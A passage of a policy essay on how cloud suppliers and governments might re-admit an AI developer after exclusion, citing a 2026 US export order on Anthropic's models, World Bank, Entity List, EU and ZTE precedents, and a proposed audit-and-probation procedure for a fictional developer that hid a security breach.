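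Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter listed them in an annex, and he reserved the right to change the names "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked despite its stronger safeguards, presumably because anyone could have signed up for it.

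Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

The June 30 letter recorded Anthropic's pledges to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, a firm that had represented Legion. The public learned of these pledges mainly from people who had seen the letter, and their accounts differ on a key word. Spencer Fane describes a promise to "detect" risks, while Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote the word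 as "deter", and a company could easily do one but not the other.

Lutnick publicly credited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). CAISI, the government's testing body, had tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both the old and new ones "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI's tests don't explain why the government judged Fable 5 too dangerous on June 12 but safe enough on June 30.

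Anthropic had argued that the order was a mistake and had also fixed the reported fault. The withdrawal treats the case as a re-admission and doesn't settle whether the order was a mistake. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no hearing. Another developer in the same position would know that a quick repair and daily talks had helped Anthropic, but not what standard it had to meet.

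### How other fields let excluded parties back in

The World Bank bars companies that commit fraud or corruption in the development projects it finances. In 2010 it changed its standard penalty from a ban of fixed length to "debarment with conditional release", which requires a company to meet stated conditions before it can return. The main condition is usually a satisfactory integrity compliance program, meaning working internal controls against fraud and corruption (World Bank, 2023). Conditions can also include disciplining or dismissing the employees responsible (World Bank, 2024).

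The World Bank normally bars a company for at least three years, though contracts already under way continue, according to Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm. The bank's Integrity Compliance Officer decides whether the company has met the conditions for release. The officer's team worked with 101 barred parties in the 2025 fiscal year and released 18, Mondaq reports. In 2021 it worked with 118 and released 30, according to GRACES. Many of the others were probably still serving their minimum periods, so these figures don't measure success rates. The engineering company SNC-Lavalin, barred for ten years in 2013, was released about two years early after working with an outside monitor.

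Getting off the US Entity List is less predictable. A listed company applies in writing to a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removal must be unanimous, so one department can keep a reformed company on the list. The rules don't specify which reforms would be enough. The June order against Anthropic had the opposite weakness, because the Commerce Department could impose and lift it alone. Kessler testified that such letters don't need the other departments' formal sign-off.

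Companies sometimes leave the Entity List by changing their conduct. The United States listed Sandvine, a maker of network-monitoring equipment, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products for censorship and for targeting activists. Sandvine withdrew from dozens of undemocratic countries and brought human rights experts into its leadership, and the United States removed it from the list that October. Its case is a closer precedent for re-admitting an unsafe developer than most listings, which concern military ties or smuggling.

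In EU public procurement, a company that has committed an offense or serious misconduct can avoid exclusion through "self-cleaning". Under the 2014 procurement directive, it has to pay or promise compensation, help investigators establish the facts, and change its technology, organization and staff to prevent a repeat. A public buyer that finds the evidence insufficient has to give reasons. A company may have to convince each new buyer separately. Germany reduces this burden by letting companies apply once to have their entries deleted early from a national register.

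| | World Bank | US Entity List | EU self-cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The barred company or person | The listed party | The company, usually when it bids |
| What it has to prove | That it has met its release conditions | No fixed standard | Compensation, cooperation and measures against a repeat |
| Time | Usually at least three years | A vote due within 30 days of circulation, which the committee can postpone; no limit on the listing | No minimum; exclusion normally lasts at most three or five years, depending on the ground |
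| Who decides | Integrity Compliance Officer | A committee of departments, unanimously | Each public buyer |

The EU's requirements would be suitable for re-admitting a developer that hid an incident, because they cover the original harm and the cover-up as well as the technical fault. An advantage of the World Bank's system is that a company knows from the start what it will have to do. But the system's usual three-year minimum would be too long for AI, and five years would be too long for an entry on a shared exclusion list.

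### A procedure for Tarn

Suppose the fictional cloud company Alder ended Tarn's contract on March 1, 2027, over the hidden break-in. No AI supplier is known to have published a re-admission procedure for such a case. Alder could use this one:

| Step | Days after exclusion | What happens | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1–30 | Tarn gives Alder, the regulator and the company it harmed a full account, with the original logs | Precedent in EU self-cleaning |
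| Repair | 31–120 | Tarn isolates its test systems, pays compensation and disciplines those who hid the incident | Precedent in EU and World Bank rules |
| Outside audit | 121–180 | An auditor tests the isolation and runs unannounced reporting drills | Precedent for outside monitors; the drills are a proposal |
| Capped access | 181–360 | Tarn can use up to 10^25 operations for training | Precedent for probation; the compute cap is a proposal |
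| Full access | From 361 | Alder removes the cap but still receives yearly audit reports | Precedent for release on conditions; the reports are a proposal |
| Renewed exclusion | Any time after re-admission | Tarn hides another incident, alters logs or deliberately exceeds the cap | Precedent for suspended bans; these triggers are a proposal |

Disconnecting the test systems would fix only part of the problem, because somebody at Tarn also decided not to report the break-in. Tarn should let engineers report incidents to the regulator without a manager's approval, and protect those who do.

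Tarn also needs some compute to show that the repairs work. Alder could lend it a small, isolated cluster that the auditor controls. The June order made no such allowance at first. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models whose safeguards the company was trying to improve. Lutnick did not exempt those employees until June 26, and then only for Mythos 5.

Tarn would pay the auditor, but Alder should approve the choice so that Tarn can't choose a lenient one. In each drill, the auditor would stage an incident and check whether Tarn reports it within 72 hours, the deadline in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The drills work only if Tarn's staff can't tell them from real incidents. If Tarn would still hide one incident in five, it would have about an 11 percent chance of reporting every incident in ten drills (0.8^10) and about a 1 percent chance in 20. The auditor could run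 ten drills during the audit and ten more during probation.

The cap on training is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. Tarn could reach it in 180 days with about 1,600 H100 chips at 40 percent utilization, which is enough for useful work on smaller models. The cap should count training at other suppliers too. Alder can't see that training, so the auditor would have to check Tarn's bills.

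On day 361 the cap should end automatically unless Alder gives written reasons for keeping it. Tarn could take those reasons to the independent expert named in their contract. A promptly reported incident shouldn't restart the exclusion by itself, because that would give Tarn the same reason to hide the next one. The owner of a shared exclusion list could remove Tarn's entry after the audit and leave other suppliers to decide whether to serve Tarn.

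### Ways re-admission can fail

A company may lie to regulators about having fixed its problems. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, settled with the US government in 2017 over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea, and officials agreed to suspend a seven-year ban on its buying American goods. ZTE told officials it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid many of them full bonuses. The Commerce Department activated the ban in April 2018, and ZTE soon had to stop its main operations. It got the ban lifted that July by paying $1 billion, putting another $400 million in escrow, replacing its board and accepting outside compliance monitors for ten years.

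The ZTE case supports relying on drills and checks of payroll records rather than written assurances, and having a penalty that officials can activate quickly. It also shows that politics can affect re-admission. In May 2018, during trade talks with China, President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business.

Private negotiation leaves room for favoritism, even if none occurs. Lutnick addressed the letters easing the June order to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, rather than to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had clashed with the administration. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that Brown was instrumental in repairing the relationship, and that Lutnick said in September, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Personal relations may not have affected the result, since Brown was also the company's chief compute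 officer and Anthropic had made a real technical repair, but outsiders can't tell without published criteria.

Five senators complained in August that the two sides had reached their deal out of public view. They asked the administration to set out how an affected company could present evidence, fix a problem and seek reconsideration (Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026)). The private talks restored the models in 18 days, much faster than most courts or committees would have. Officials could be more open and keep that speed by publishing the conditions when they impose an order and the test results when they lift it, leaving out details that would help attackers.

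Anthropic has since proposed that officials be required to ask a court before blocking a risky model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. A judge could then state in the order the conditions for lifting the block.

The owners of an excluded developer may also avoid the procedure by starting a new company. If Tarn's founders opened Wren Labs, they could each stay below the 25 percent threshold in Alder's ownership check and appoint a friend as chief executive. Alder should ask any new customer planning a very large training run whether its founders, directors or senior managers held any of those roles at an excluded developer in the past two years. A false answer would itself be grounds for ending the contract.

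A truthful yes shouldn't lead to automatic refusal, since an engineer who objected to the cover-up may be the person Wren most needs. If the people who hid the incident control Wren, it should complete Tarn's remaining steps. If new owners bought Tarn and removed those people, that could count toward the repair, but Alder should still require the audit, because the new owners would have inherited Tarn's test systems and reporting habits.
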